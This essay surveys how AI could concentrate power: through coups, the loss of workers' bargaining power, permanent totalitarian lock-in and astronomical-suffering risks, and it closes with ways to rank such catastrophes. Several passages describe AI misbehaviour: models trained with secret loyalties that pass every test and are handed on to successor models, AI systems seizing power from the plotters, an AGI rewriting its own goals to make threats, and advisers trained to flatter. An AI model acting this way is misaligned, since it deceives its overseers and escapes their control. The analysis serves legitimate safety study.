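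In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded the army and the KGB, the security service. But the KGB's special forces refused to storm the building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each with a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is only 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, that chance rises to 59 per cent. Real officers watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so 12 per cent may well be too low. But replacing the 15 commanders would also remove 15 people who could warn the government.

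This check on rulers has often been weak. Bryan Caplan's *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2008) criticises the economist Ludwig von Mises's view that the threat of revolution forced dictators to choose the same policies a democracy would have chosen. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. It became less secure when people near the top lost faith in it. This suggests that a ruler would gain more freedom by automating the army and ministries than by automating the factories.

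### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country.

A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Someone has to decide whose orders an automated army follows and what happens when those orders break the law. A human soldier swears an oath to the constitution and can decide that an order violates it, but a head of state might insist that the machines simply obey him, perhaps for the sake of speed or security.

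An AI system's loyalties could also be secret. A few people at an AI company might train a model to behave normally in every test but obey them when they tried to seize power. If the army, the police and the tax office all bought systems based on that model, the plotters would have help inside each of them without recruiting anyone. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so they could pass the loyalty on to later models without the human developers knowing.

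The third way to gain power is through exclusive access to the best AI systems. Before a developer releases its best system, its leaders could use thousands of copies to plan strategy, write propaganda, break into computers or design weapons. Their opponents would have only older systems. A government that controlled a national AI project could use the same advantage against its opposition.

These methods also work together. For example, people with exclusive access to the strongest system would be better at hiding loyalties in other systems.

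Davidson and colleagues think institutions can resist a coup. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with one, whoever asks. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in these systems, and several parts of government could share access to the strongest capabilities, so that none had sole access. If these measures worked, automation might make coups harder, because a machine that reliably refused illegal orders couldn't be frightened or bribed.

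The people who train an AI system can usually remove its refusals of harmful requests. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, used a version without its safeguards against hacking. Refusals therefore protect the public from ordinary users, but protecting the public from a developer's own leaders requires someone else to check which versions those leaders are running and what they are using them for.

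The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup would make it easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power instead, because the plotters would depend on the systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. If the systems did hand power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that they were doing what their users wanted. The risk of losing power to the systems might deter a cautious plotter but might not deter a reckless one. The rest of the population would lose power whether the plotters or the AI systems took over.

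### Losing bargaining power without a coup

A small group could also gain power without breaking any law. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful people invest in everyone else largely because they profit from it. Companies need skilled staff, and governments need people who earn wages and pay tax. If AI did the work, that incentive would disappear. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare the result to the "resource curse" of states that depend on oil revenue.

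Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year for 12 years on a child's schooling, $120,000 in all. If the schooling raises the tax that person pays by $8,000 a year over a 40-year career, the government gets back $320,000. If AI takes people's jobs, the government gets nothing back and would no longer lose money by closing schools. It might still pay for them because parents vote or because its ministers care about children.

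Drago and Laine focus more than Kulveit and colleagues on the people who still benefit. They expect layoffs to come in waves and today's power structures to become permanent, with no routes left for social mobility. Today, a talented person without capital can found a company or rise through an organisation. If only the owners of computer chips could buy talent, the people who owned the chips at the start might keep their advantage indefinitely.

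Norway is a counterexample to a strict version of the resource curse. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has used much of the money for its current and future citizens. This suggests that institutions matter as much as incentives, and that a country should have good institutions before the new income arrives. However, Norway still needs workers for most of its economy, so its example doesn't show what a democracy would do if it hardly needed them.

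Drago and Laine propose developing technologies that keep people relevant and others that prevent AI catastrophes. A company would have little reason to choose a tool that helps its staff over a cheaper one that replaces them, so governments or charities would probably have to fund this work, at least at first.

### Who can use the strongest models in 2026?

Developers already limit some capabilities to small groups. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. Ordinary users get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October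 2026).

Developers also have models that nobody outside can use. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Outsiders can therefore underestimate what a developer's own staff can do.

These restrictions are reasonable, since a tool that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous in the hands of criminals. But the restrictions also leave a few companies to decide who gets such a tool, and those companies always have it themselves. None of this is evidence that anyone is planning a coup.

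The main reason to doubt that exclusive access would lead to lasting power is that rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project put the leading American company's head start at two months or less. Models that anyone can download are further behind, but not so far that they couldn't catch up. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its downloadable MiMo-V2.6-Pro (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026).

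A two-month lead seems too short to build new kinds of weapons and armies. It might be enough for a coup, which can succeed or fail in days, if the machines that would carry it out were already in place. A company with a short lead is therefore much less dangerous to a country with few automated weapons and ministries than to one with many.

At the end of September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). An auditor with enough access might discover a hidden loyalty in one of the companies' AI systems. But the accord is voluntary, and the president was to choose the person who oversees it, so it would do little to stop a president who wanted those systems to obey him.

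### Could such a regime last?

Dictatorships have been common in history, but so far all of them have eventually ended or changed. A new dictatorship would be far worse if it became locked in, meaning very hard to reverse for a very long time.

Caplan considers the most extreme kind of dictatorship, totalitarianism, in which a government tries to control nearly every area of life and remake people to fit an ideology. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Mao's government 65 million. He asks whether these totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky that they ended.

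Caplan thinks these regimes ended mostly through luck. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war that Hitler could have avoided. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Gorbachev lost control of his reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan argues that these regimes could have lasted longer if they had tried harder to choose hardliners as successors.

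One reason they didn't is that officials could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbours might be able to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as secure, since their officials would see no richer or happier country abroad.

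The choice of successor matters so much because the risk accumulates with each succession. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years, and each new leader has an 80 per cent chance of preserving the system. The regime then has an 11 per cent chance of lasting 200 years (ten successions) and about one chance in 70,000 of lasting a thousand years (50 successions). If some technology raised each leader's chance of preserving the system to 99 per cent, the regime would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

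In 2008, Caplan thought that brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify secret sceptics in the ruling party, and that life-extending drugs or surgery might keep one leader in office for centuries. He expected better surveillance to matter less, because regimes had already kept whole nations afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

AI could solve the succession problem more directly. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime could store its goals as digital information and have AI systems carry them out, even after its leaders died. Because digital files can be copied exactly, the regime could keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. When something unforeseen happened, it could ask a copy of the original system what the founders would have wanted. They think institutions built this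 way could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. They argue that this would be technically feasible, which doesn't mean anyone will do it. It would also require AI systems that reliably share the regime's goals, which nobody yet knows how to build.

AI might also correct a weakness that Caplan describes. People in such regimes are often afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser could report bad news without that fear, but a dictator who rewarded it for pleasing answers might soon train it to flatter as well.

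Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall at all. The last figure is low almost by definition, because a world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. His numbers also imply at most a 20 per cent chance of a single world state, since a quarter of any higher figure would exceed his overall 5 per cent. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, and he made them long before today's AI systems existed.

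*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also judges such lock-in not particularly likely, because a regime would have to solve hard technical problems while its citizens and the rest of the world resisted. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* is more pessimistic. It lists institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the future's course, and considers them fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, though it isn't very confident that they will occur. Resistance is a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, but a weaker one if the regime already has an automated army, because its citizens would have lost the means of resistance that worked before.

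Attempts to prevent other disasters could make this one more likely. Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might later turn totalitarian with no free country left outside it. An international body with the power to inspect every large data centre might stop a dangerous AI project, but anyone who took control of that body would have much of what they needed to rule the world.

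### Does it matter who the rulers are?

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that malevolent people are unusually likely to end up in power. It looks at four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and guilt), and sadism (pleasure in causing pain). Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often want power very badly, and a talent for deceit may help them get it.

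Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film of their deaths repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. Althaus and Baumann contrast them with autocrats who used their power more gently, including Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, to show that individual rulers make a difference even in similar systems.

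They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, because historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and ideology or political chaos may explain the worst atrocities better than personality does. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make wars, extremism and permanent dictatorship more likely. Their argument is stronger for a future in which AI has removed the other restraints on a ruler, because the ruler's personality would then have more influence on what happens.

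A ruling group is safer than a single dictator in some ways but not in all. Suppose 1 per cent of people have very high levels of these traits and are five times as likely as others to reach the top. They would make up about 5 per cent of leaders, and a ruling group of ten would have about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The other members might restrain that person, or they might lose a power struggle to someone more willing to kill.

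Althaus and Baumann would like reliable tests for malevolence in people who want to lead governments or AI companies. Questionnaires are easy to cheat on, and hardly anyone has studied the most dangerous people, because they have enough self-control to avoid prison and psychiatrists. Asking former colleagues might work better. But even a good test would make many mistakes. In the same example, a test that caught 90 per cent of malevolent leaders and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others would correctly flag 43 leaders in every thousand and wrongly flag 95. A ruling party could also use such a test as an excuse to remove its rivals.

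Such people also don't always seem wicked, even to themselves. *What is malevolence* notes that dark traits can exist alongside moral convictions. A ruler who sincerely believed he was saving the world might be harder to recognise than an openly selfish one, and followers would support him more readily.

### One state over all the others

A state could use AI to gain power over other states, whether or not its own citizens had a say. With a decisive strategic advantage, it might be able to disable their weapons, take over their computer networks or outproduce them by so much that they had to accept its terms.

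Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to one state dominating the others. A country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate, however advanced the attacker's computers are. The leading state would have to find and disable nearly every missile and submarine, or build a defence that stopped nearly every warhead, and it would have to be sure that this would work without a full test. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, though it had few bombs at first and may not have wanted to.

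Rivals might also catch up before the lead became decisive. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subjugate the others, but Caplan replies that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Stalin's Soviet Union developed its own atomic bomb very quickly by making it the top priority. But a rival that learned how an AI system works would still need the chips and power stations to run it. If AI was also speeding up the leader's research, the leader could pull further ahead even while its secrets leaked.

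Rivals that fear falling too far behind have a reason to attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state racing for superintelligence threatens everyone else's survival, because it will either lose control of the system or be able to use it against them. They predict that other states will therefore disable the project before it is finished. Those states might begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

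They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects the others to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence would have an advantage over racing, since it slows both sides down, but doubts that sabotage would keep working. Large projects with state support might become very well protected, partly because AI would improve surveillance. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missiles, which would make it dangerously unstable.

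Suppose a state thinks a rival's project has a 30 per cent chance of giving the rival permanent dominance, and it scores both that outcome and a major war at 200 units of harm. The expected harm from the project is then 60 units. A cyberattack would stop the project half the time, which reduces expected harm by 30 units, and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, which adds 10. The state attacks. The rival then protects its computers so well that cyberattacks succeed only one time in ten. Another cyberattack would reduce expected harm by only 6 units and still add 10, so only missiles are left. Missiles would stop the project nine times in ten, which reduces expected harm by 54 units, but they have an even chance of starting a war, which adds 100. The state holds back, and the rival has no reason to stop. But if the state came to think the rival's chance of dominance was above 56 per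 cent, it would expect less harm from firing the missiles than from holding back.

Peace would then depend on how well each government could judge a project it can't inspect. Radar can detect a missile launch, but an improved training method may leave no visible trace. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, or the researchers' knowledge if they survive. MAIM probably works better against projects that need one enormous, vulnerable site than against those that can spread their work across many small ones.

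Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the United States, which they think would typically end in extreme escalation. Such a project could also be dangerous at home. To win the race, the government would bring the best researchers, most of the chips and the strongest models under one command. Whoever was in charge would have exclusive access to systems that no court, legislature or rival company could match.

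## Which outcomes could be worse than human extinction?

Some researchers think a future with powerful AI could be worse than human extinction, because a world with nobody in it at least contains no suffering. They call this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

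Suffering could reach that scale if civilisations spread through space and ran minds on computers. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion were miserable, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than 100,000 times the number of land animals people kill for meat each year. So a future could meet the definition even if nearly everyone in it was happy.

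*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that concentrates on s-risks, gives a more extreme example, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The Center counts this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, since humanity would still have fulfilled most of its potential. It has since redefined s-risks as events that would cause a lot of suffering compared with the amount people should expect in the future. Under this definition, an analyst who expects more suffering would require an event to be worse before counting it as an s-risk.

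Sotala and Gloor argue that some futures would be worse than extinction, just as some individual lives can be worse than death. In one study of seriously ill hospital patients, most rated conditions such as relying on a feeding tube or being unable to leave bed as worse than death. Their answers were mostly predictions about conditions they had not experienced, but some people in such conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

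To extend the idea to whole civilisations, they score a mostly happy life at +1, a mostly unhappy one at −1 and no life at 0. Extinction adds nothing to the total, so a future is worse than extinction if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the lives that will ever exist. Suppose 3 billion unhappy people and 1 billion happy ones live in the next thousand years, and 10 billion happy people live after that. The first period scores −2 billion, but the whole future scores +8 billion and so is better than extinction. The scoring is crude, since it treats a dreary life and a lifetime of torture as equally bad.

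### Suffering by accident, on purpose and by neglect

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something that powerful people or AI systems want. Factory farming has this structure, because shoppers want cheap meat and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals miserable. The victims are too weak to refuse or retaliate, so those who cause their suffering face almost no consequences. Baumann doesn't count today's farms as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to be several orders of magnitude greater.

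In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, perhaps out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. A larger power gap lets one cruel person do more harm. A sadist who could otherwise hurt only a few people might hurt trillions of digital minds if they controlled a planet's computers.

Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful party causes, such as the hunger, disease and injury of wild animals. Here the gap is between those who suffer and those who could help them but don't. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni (2023) suggests that a future civilisation might ignore animals on other planets because it didn't care about them, had other uses for its resources, or feared making things worse. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others because nobody has seen signs of life elsewhere. But DiGiovanni argues that the Milky Way may have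 billions of planets able to support life, and that animals could live on some of them without a civilisation that astronomers could detect. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would be incidental rather than natural.

Baumann calls his examples informed guesses. He thinks all of them together could matter less than s-risks nobody has imagined, just as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have predicted the atomic bomb.

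### Powerless minds in vast numbers

The number of land animals killed for meat rose from about 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites, though few of the people involved wanted animals to suffer. Digital workers could also suffer in large numbers, even if few people wanted them to, if they were capable of suffering and their owners could copy them at will.

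A superintelligence that needed billions of subordinate systems might make them able to feel pain if this made them work better. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way of doing so. The superintelligence would not necessarily feel empathy for these systems, because people evolved empathy in groups whose members depended on each other.

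Such workers might also have little pleasure to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing danger, while joy encourages play, which builds general skills and friendships. A ruler who wanted reliable workers might have much more use for the specific responses. But this argument rests on several guesses. Engineers can already change a machine's behaviour with an error signal, and that is no evidence that the machine feels anything.

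An AI system could also cause suffering through its research. To study human psychology, it might simulate people in detail, put them through thousands of situations and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligence appears, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime". Less realistic simulations are less likely to contain someone who can suffer, but they also give worse predictions, so a researcher can't easily avoid the problem by using them.

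Sotala and Gloor report a counterargument by the writer Ben West, that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". People use factory farms because they are efficient, and would abandon them if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. If painless digital workers were as cheap and capable as suffering ones, most of this danger might disappear without anyone becoming kinder. But nobody knows whether they would be, and lazy people might still enjoy games whose simulated characters really felt their injuries.

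All these possibilities assume that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Some think suffering depends on how a system processes information, so a computer that processed information the same way as a suffering brain would suffer too. Others think it depends on something that computers lack, perhaps a living body. In their view, a computer that simulates pain doesn't feel it, just as a computer that simulates rain doesn't get wet. Suffering might also be possible in machines but rare, for instance if it requires a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed.

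It is hard to see what evidence would settle whether AI systems can feel pain. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain, but other vertebrates share ancestors and similar nervous systems with humans, and AI systems do not. Whether an AI system complains of pain may not settle the question either, since it could be repeating what people have written about pain or have learned not to complain.

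### Threats that someone carries out

Somebody could also create suffering to pressure a rival. If one AI system cares about suffering and another does not, the second could threaten to create billions of miserable minds unless the first hands over territory or computing power. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

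In a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Jesse Clifton examines why anyone would carry out such a threat. Suppose one party demands something worth 10 units to each side and threatens to do 100 units of harm if the target refuses. Once the target has refused, the threatener would gain nothing by carrying out the threat and would lose 2 units. If both sides are rational and will never meet again, the target can foresee this and safely refuse.

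The threat becomes believable if the threatener has a reputation to protect or has made itself unable to back down. People also punish others even when they lose something by doing so. In experiments where one player proposes how to split some money, the other often rejects an unfair offer, even though both then get nothing. AI systems that learned from human behaviour might do the same.

Advanced AI systems might be unusually good at making binding commitments, because they could alter themselves and let an opponent inspect the result. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, might even change its own goals to become better at making and resisting threats.

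A target facing a believable threat would rather lose 10 than 100. But it can protect itself by committing in advance never to give in, provided the threatener finds out in time. If each side commits before it learns what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose. In the example, the threatener gains on average as long as more than one target in six gives in. If one in four gave in, the threatener would carry out three-quarters of its threats and still come out ahead, because in every four attempts it would gain 10 once and lose 2 three times, for a total gain of 4. The fewer resources it takes to create suffering, the more refusals a threatener can face and still gain on average.

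Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers whether very capable systems would reach a bargain instead of fighting. They might let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor bound to keep their agreement. However, AI systems could become able to start a war before they could do either. Showing an opponent everything can also reveal a weakness. Even perfectly honest systems could commit to incompatible demands before knowing what the other side would accept.

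Training could make conflict more likely if developers always keep the system that does best compared with its rivals. A system that gives up 3 points to make a rival lose 5 would then improve its relative position. Clifton still thinks it quite unlikely that an AI system would care only about making its opponent worse off.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that hidden information and an inability to make credible promises are especially likely to cause conflict between humans and AI, partly because it is hard to measure what AI systems can do. These problems make war more plausible, but most wars would not involve suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

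Dangerous threats of this kind require at least two strong parties, since a party with a decisive strategic advantage could take what it wanted without making threats. A balance of power could therefore protect strong parties from each other but put the minds they use as hostages in more danger.

Clifton's agenda suggests a partial remedy called a surrogate goal. An AI system that cared about suffering would commit itself to treating some harmless event, such as a simulation of clouds, as equally bad. If threatening to simulate clouds took slightly fewer resources than threatening to create suffering, a rational opponent would make the cloud threat, and carrying it out would hurt nobody. But the opponent would have to believe that the system had this goal, and the system would have to give in to threats about as often as before. Otherwise the opponent would go back to threatening to create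 suffering.

### Cruel and fanatical rulers

A ruler who used AI to gain lasting control could cause enormous suffering even with no rival to threaten. Until now, a tyrant's cruelty to a victim has ended when one of them died. Future technology might keep a prisoner alive indefinitely, or let the ruler run many copies of the prisoner's mind.

Sadism is fairly rare, but DiGiovanni notes that people commonly think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others. Because this belief appears throughout history, it may be more likely than sadism to survive into the distant future. A dictator could also use extreme punishments to display power.

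A fanatic might not want anyone to suffer but still care more about something else. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Attitudes later changed, but they could not have changed if AI systems had been enforcing the old ones forever.

Dividing power among many people would not necessarily prevent such cruelty. Sotala and Gloor consider a plan to give every living person a planet or galaxy to run without any rules. Each owner would have complete power over the minds in their territory, and Sotala and Gloor conclude that some would almost certainly use it to inflict suffering. If one in a million did so, a population of 8 billion would produce 8,000 such places.

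### Could superintelligence prevent these outcomes?

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could prevent nearly all of this suffering if it became the world's single highest authority. It could ban cruel simulations and stop people from threatening each other. It could also end the competition that makes companies and states sacrifice welfare to keep up with rivals. Ending that competition would help if, as Bostrom fears, anxious or unhappy digital workers were more productive than happy ones.

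The same power would make a superintelligence with the wrong goals very dangerous, especially if its goals were almost right. An AI system indifferent to people might have little reason to create human-like minds. One that wanted to fill the universe with people, but misunderstood what makes them happy, could create suffering everywhere it went. DiGiovanni cites a small error of this kind at OpenAI in 2019. Developers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

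Sotala and Gloor propose reducing this danger by giving AI systems a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goals fail a safety check. The fallback would only need to avoid a terrible future. But they warn against using "reduce suffering" as the fallback, because rivals could then influence the system by threatening to cause more suffering.

DiGiovanni doubts that work on making AI share human values reliably reduces s-risks. Such work makes an indifferent superintelligence less likely, but partial success could produce an AI system whose goals are nearly right, and full success could give a cruel ruler more obedient AI systems.

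### How likely are they?

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. They give no probabilities for either, and their evidence is much weaker than the claim, since it is mostly a list of ways s-risks could come about. DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction, and acknowledges that nobody has made a case that s-risks are highly probable.

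The two positions are partly about different futures. Sotala and Gloor's definition includes a huge and mostly happy civilisation in which a tiny minority suffers, and that could be about as likely as extinction. DiGiovanni's comparison concerns the worst cases, and it deserves some weight because the Center on Long-Term Risk has good reason to stress how likely they are. In 2016 the Center also expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, though it thought estimates of a million times more happiness were overconfident.

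Critics often call s-risks too speculative to plan for. The Center replies that each scenario may be improbable, but only one has to happen. With ten independent scenarios, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. But many of the scenarios depend on the same assumptions. If all ten required digital minds that can suffer, and there was only a 5 per cent chance that such minds were possible, the chance of at least one could not exceed 5 per cent. The Center also replies that evolution produced vast numbers of suffering animals without having any goals. This precedent shows that suffering can arise without malice, but it doesn't show that machines can suffer.

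Another objection is that hardly anyone wants suffering. One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda argued that an amoral AI would have no reason to prefer people suffering to people not existing, and that threats are the most plausible exception. Another commenter replied that if an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01 per cent of its resources for nature simulations or realistic games with conscious characters, it would cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. The first commenter then limited the objection to futures in which someone deliberately creates large-scale suffering.

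The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that even a weak preference for happiness could be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering. Suppose a civilisation devotes 1 per cent of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, while a few sadists devote 0.01 per cent to producing pain. If pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce and matter equally, there would be a hundred times as much pleasure as pain. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but the sadists could still have an astronomical number of victims.

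People disagree deeply about whether happiness elsewhere can make up for that suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly all plausible moral views, including those based on rights or human flourishing, give some weight to preventing extreme suffering. This gives almost everyone a good reason to want fewer s-risks, but it does not show that anyone should worry about them more than about extinction.

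## How can outcomes of different kinds be ranked by how bad they are?

How bad an outcome is depends mainly on how many it affects, how severely, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. Two outcomes are easy to compare when one is worse on all four counts, but this is seldom true of the worst outcomes. For example, extinction is irreversible but nobody suffers afterwards, while people under a dictatorship might overthrow it but suffer until they do.

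### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (the size of the group in danger), its intensity (how badly the event would affect each member) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, he combines three scopes (personal, local and global) with two intensities (endurable and terminal) to get six types of risk. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide in one country is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal.

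Bostrom later added a wider scope that includes future generations. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) extends the grid further by adding a level of severity for fates worse than death, such as lifelong torture with no escape, and a level of scope for harms that affect all sentient life in the universe. S-risks are in the corner where both scope and severity are greatest.

The original grid has no axis for time. Ageing, for example, eventually kills everyone now alive, but humanity continues because new people are born. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* therefore separates how widely a harm spreads across the world from how far it extends across generations. Very different futures, such as a cruel global dictatorship and a steep decline in human intelligence, can still fall into the same category.

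The grid also doesn't show how to trade scope against severity, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether an endurable harm to everyone is worse than a fatal one to a single nation. Critics also find its terms too narrow. *Endgame Philosophy* complains that researchers on existential risk pay very little attention to work on genocide, and partly blames Bostrom's terminology. Defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction would be narrower still. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers extinction a useful concept that leaves out some of the cases analysts care about.

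### Why duration matters so much

One regime might be ten times as cruel as another and could last ten thousand times as long. If a regime has the same chance, *h*, of ending each year, its expected length is 1/*h* years. To see why, call the expected length *L*. The regime lasts one year, and with probability 1 − *h* it continues with the same prospects. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *h*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*h*. A 2 per cent yearly chance of ending gives an expected length of 50 years, and a chance of one in a million gives a million years.

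Analysts who are unsure about *h* should average the expected lengths implied by its possible values, rather than the values themselves. Suppose they give a 90 per cent probability to *h* being 2 per cent and a 10 per cent probability to it being 0.001 per cent. The expected length is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100,000, or about 10,000 years. Averaging the two values of *h* first would give only 56 years. Nearly all the expected length comes from the less likely case, in which the regime is very stable.

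The formula also assumes that *h* stays constant, but a regime can use its time in power to make itself more secure. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a dictator who is secure for only ten years at first. He uses those years to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and by then he has AI that can keep him in power indefinitely. Calculating 1/*h* from his first year would badly underestimate how long he stays in power.

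### A comparison per century

A simple invented example shows how the ranking depends on ethics. The figures below are units of good and suffering per century.

| Outcome | Good | Suffering | Good minus suffering | Loss against the good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Oppressive regime | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| S-risk outcome | 1 | 6 | −5 | 15 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

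If outcomes are ranked by how much worse they are than the good future, the s-risk outcome is worst (15), followed by extinction (10) and the regime (8). If only suffering counts, the s-risk outcome is still worst (6), but the regime is second (3) and extinction is last (0, leaving aside the suffering of dying).

Many people's views are somewhere between these two. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of good, the regime scores 5 − 3*w* per century and extinction scores 0, so the regime is worse whenever *w* is above 5/3. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and every number in the table could still disagree about whether extinction or oppression is worse, because one sets *w* at 1 and the other at 2.

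How long an outcome lasts can also change its rank. Over the next 100 centuries, a regime that lasted ten centuries and then gave way to the good future would lose 80 units, while immediate extinction would lose 1,000. An s-risk outcome that ended after five centuries would lose 75 units, far less than the 800 lost under a regime that lasted the whole time. The permanent regime would also cause more suffering, 300 units compared with 30. The kind of outcome is therefore a poor guide to how bad it is unless the analyst also knows how long it would last.

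### Whose lives count, and does freedom?

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead argues that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on ethical questions such as whether it matters that people exist in the future, and whether each further period in which humanity flourishes adds less value than the one before. If each century counted for 1 per cent less than the previous one, even an endless good future would be worth only 1,000 units in the example. A regime that lasted 10,000 years would then do 63 per cent as much damage as a permanent one, so extra duration would matter much less.

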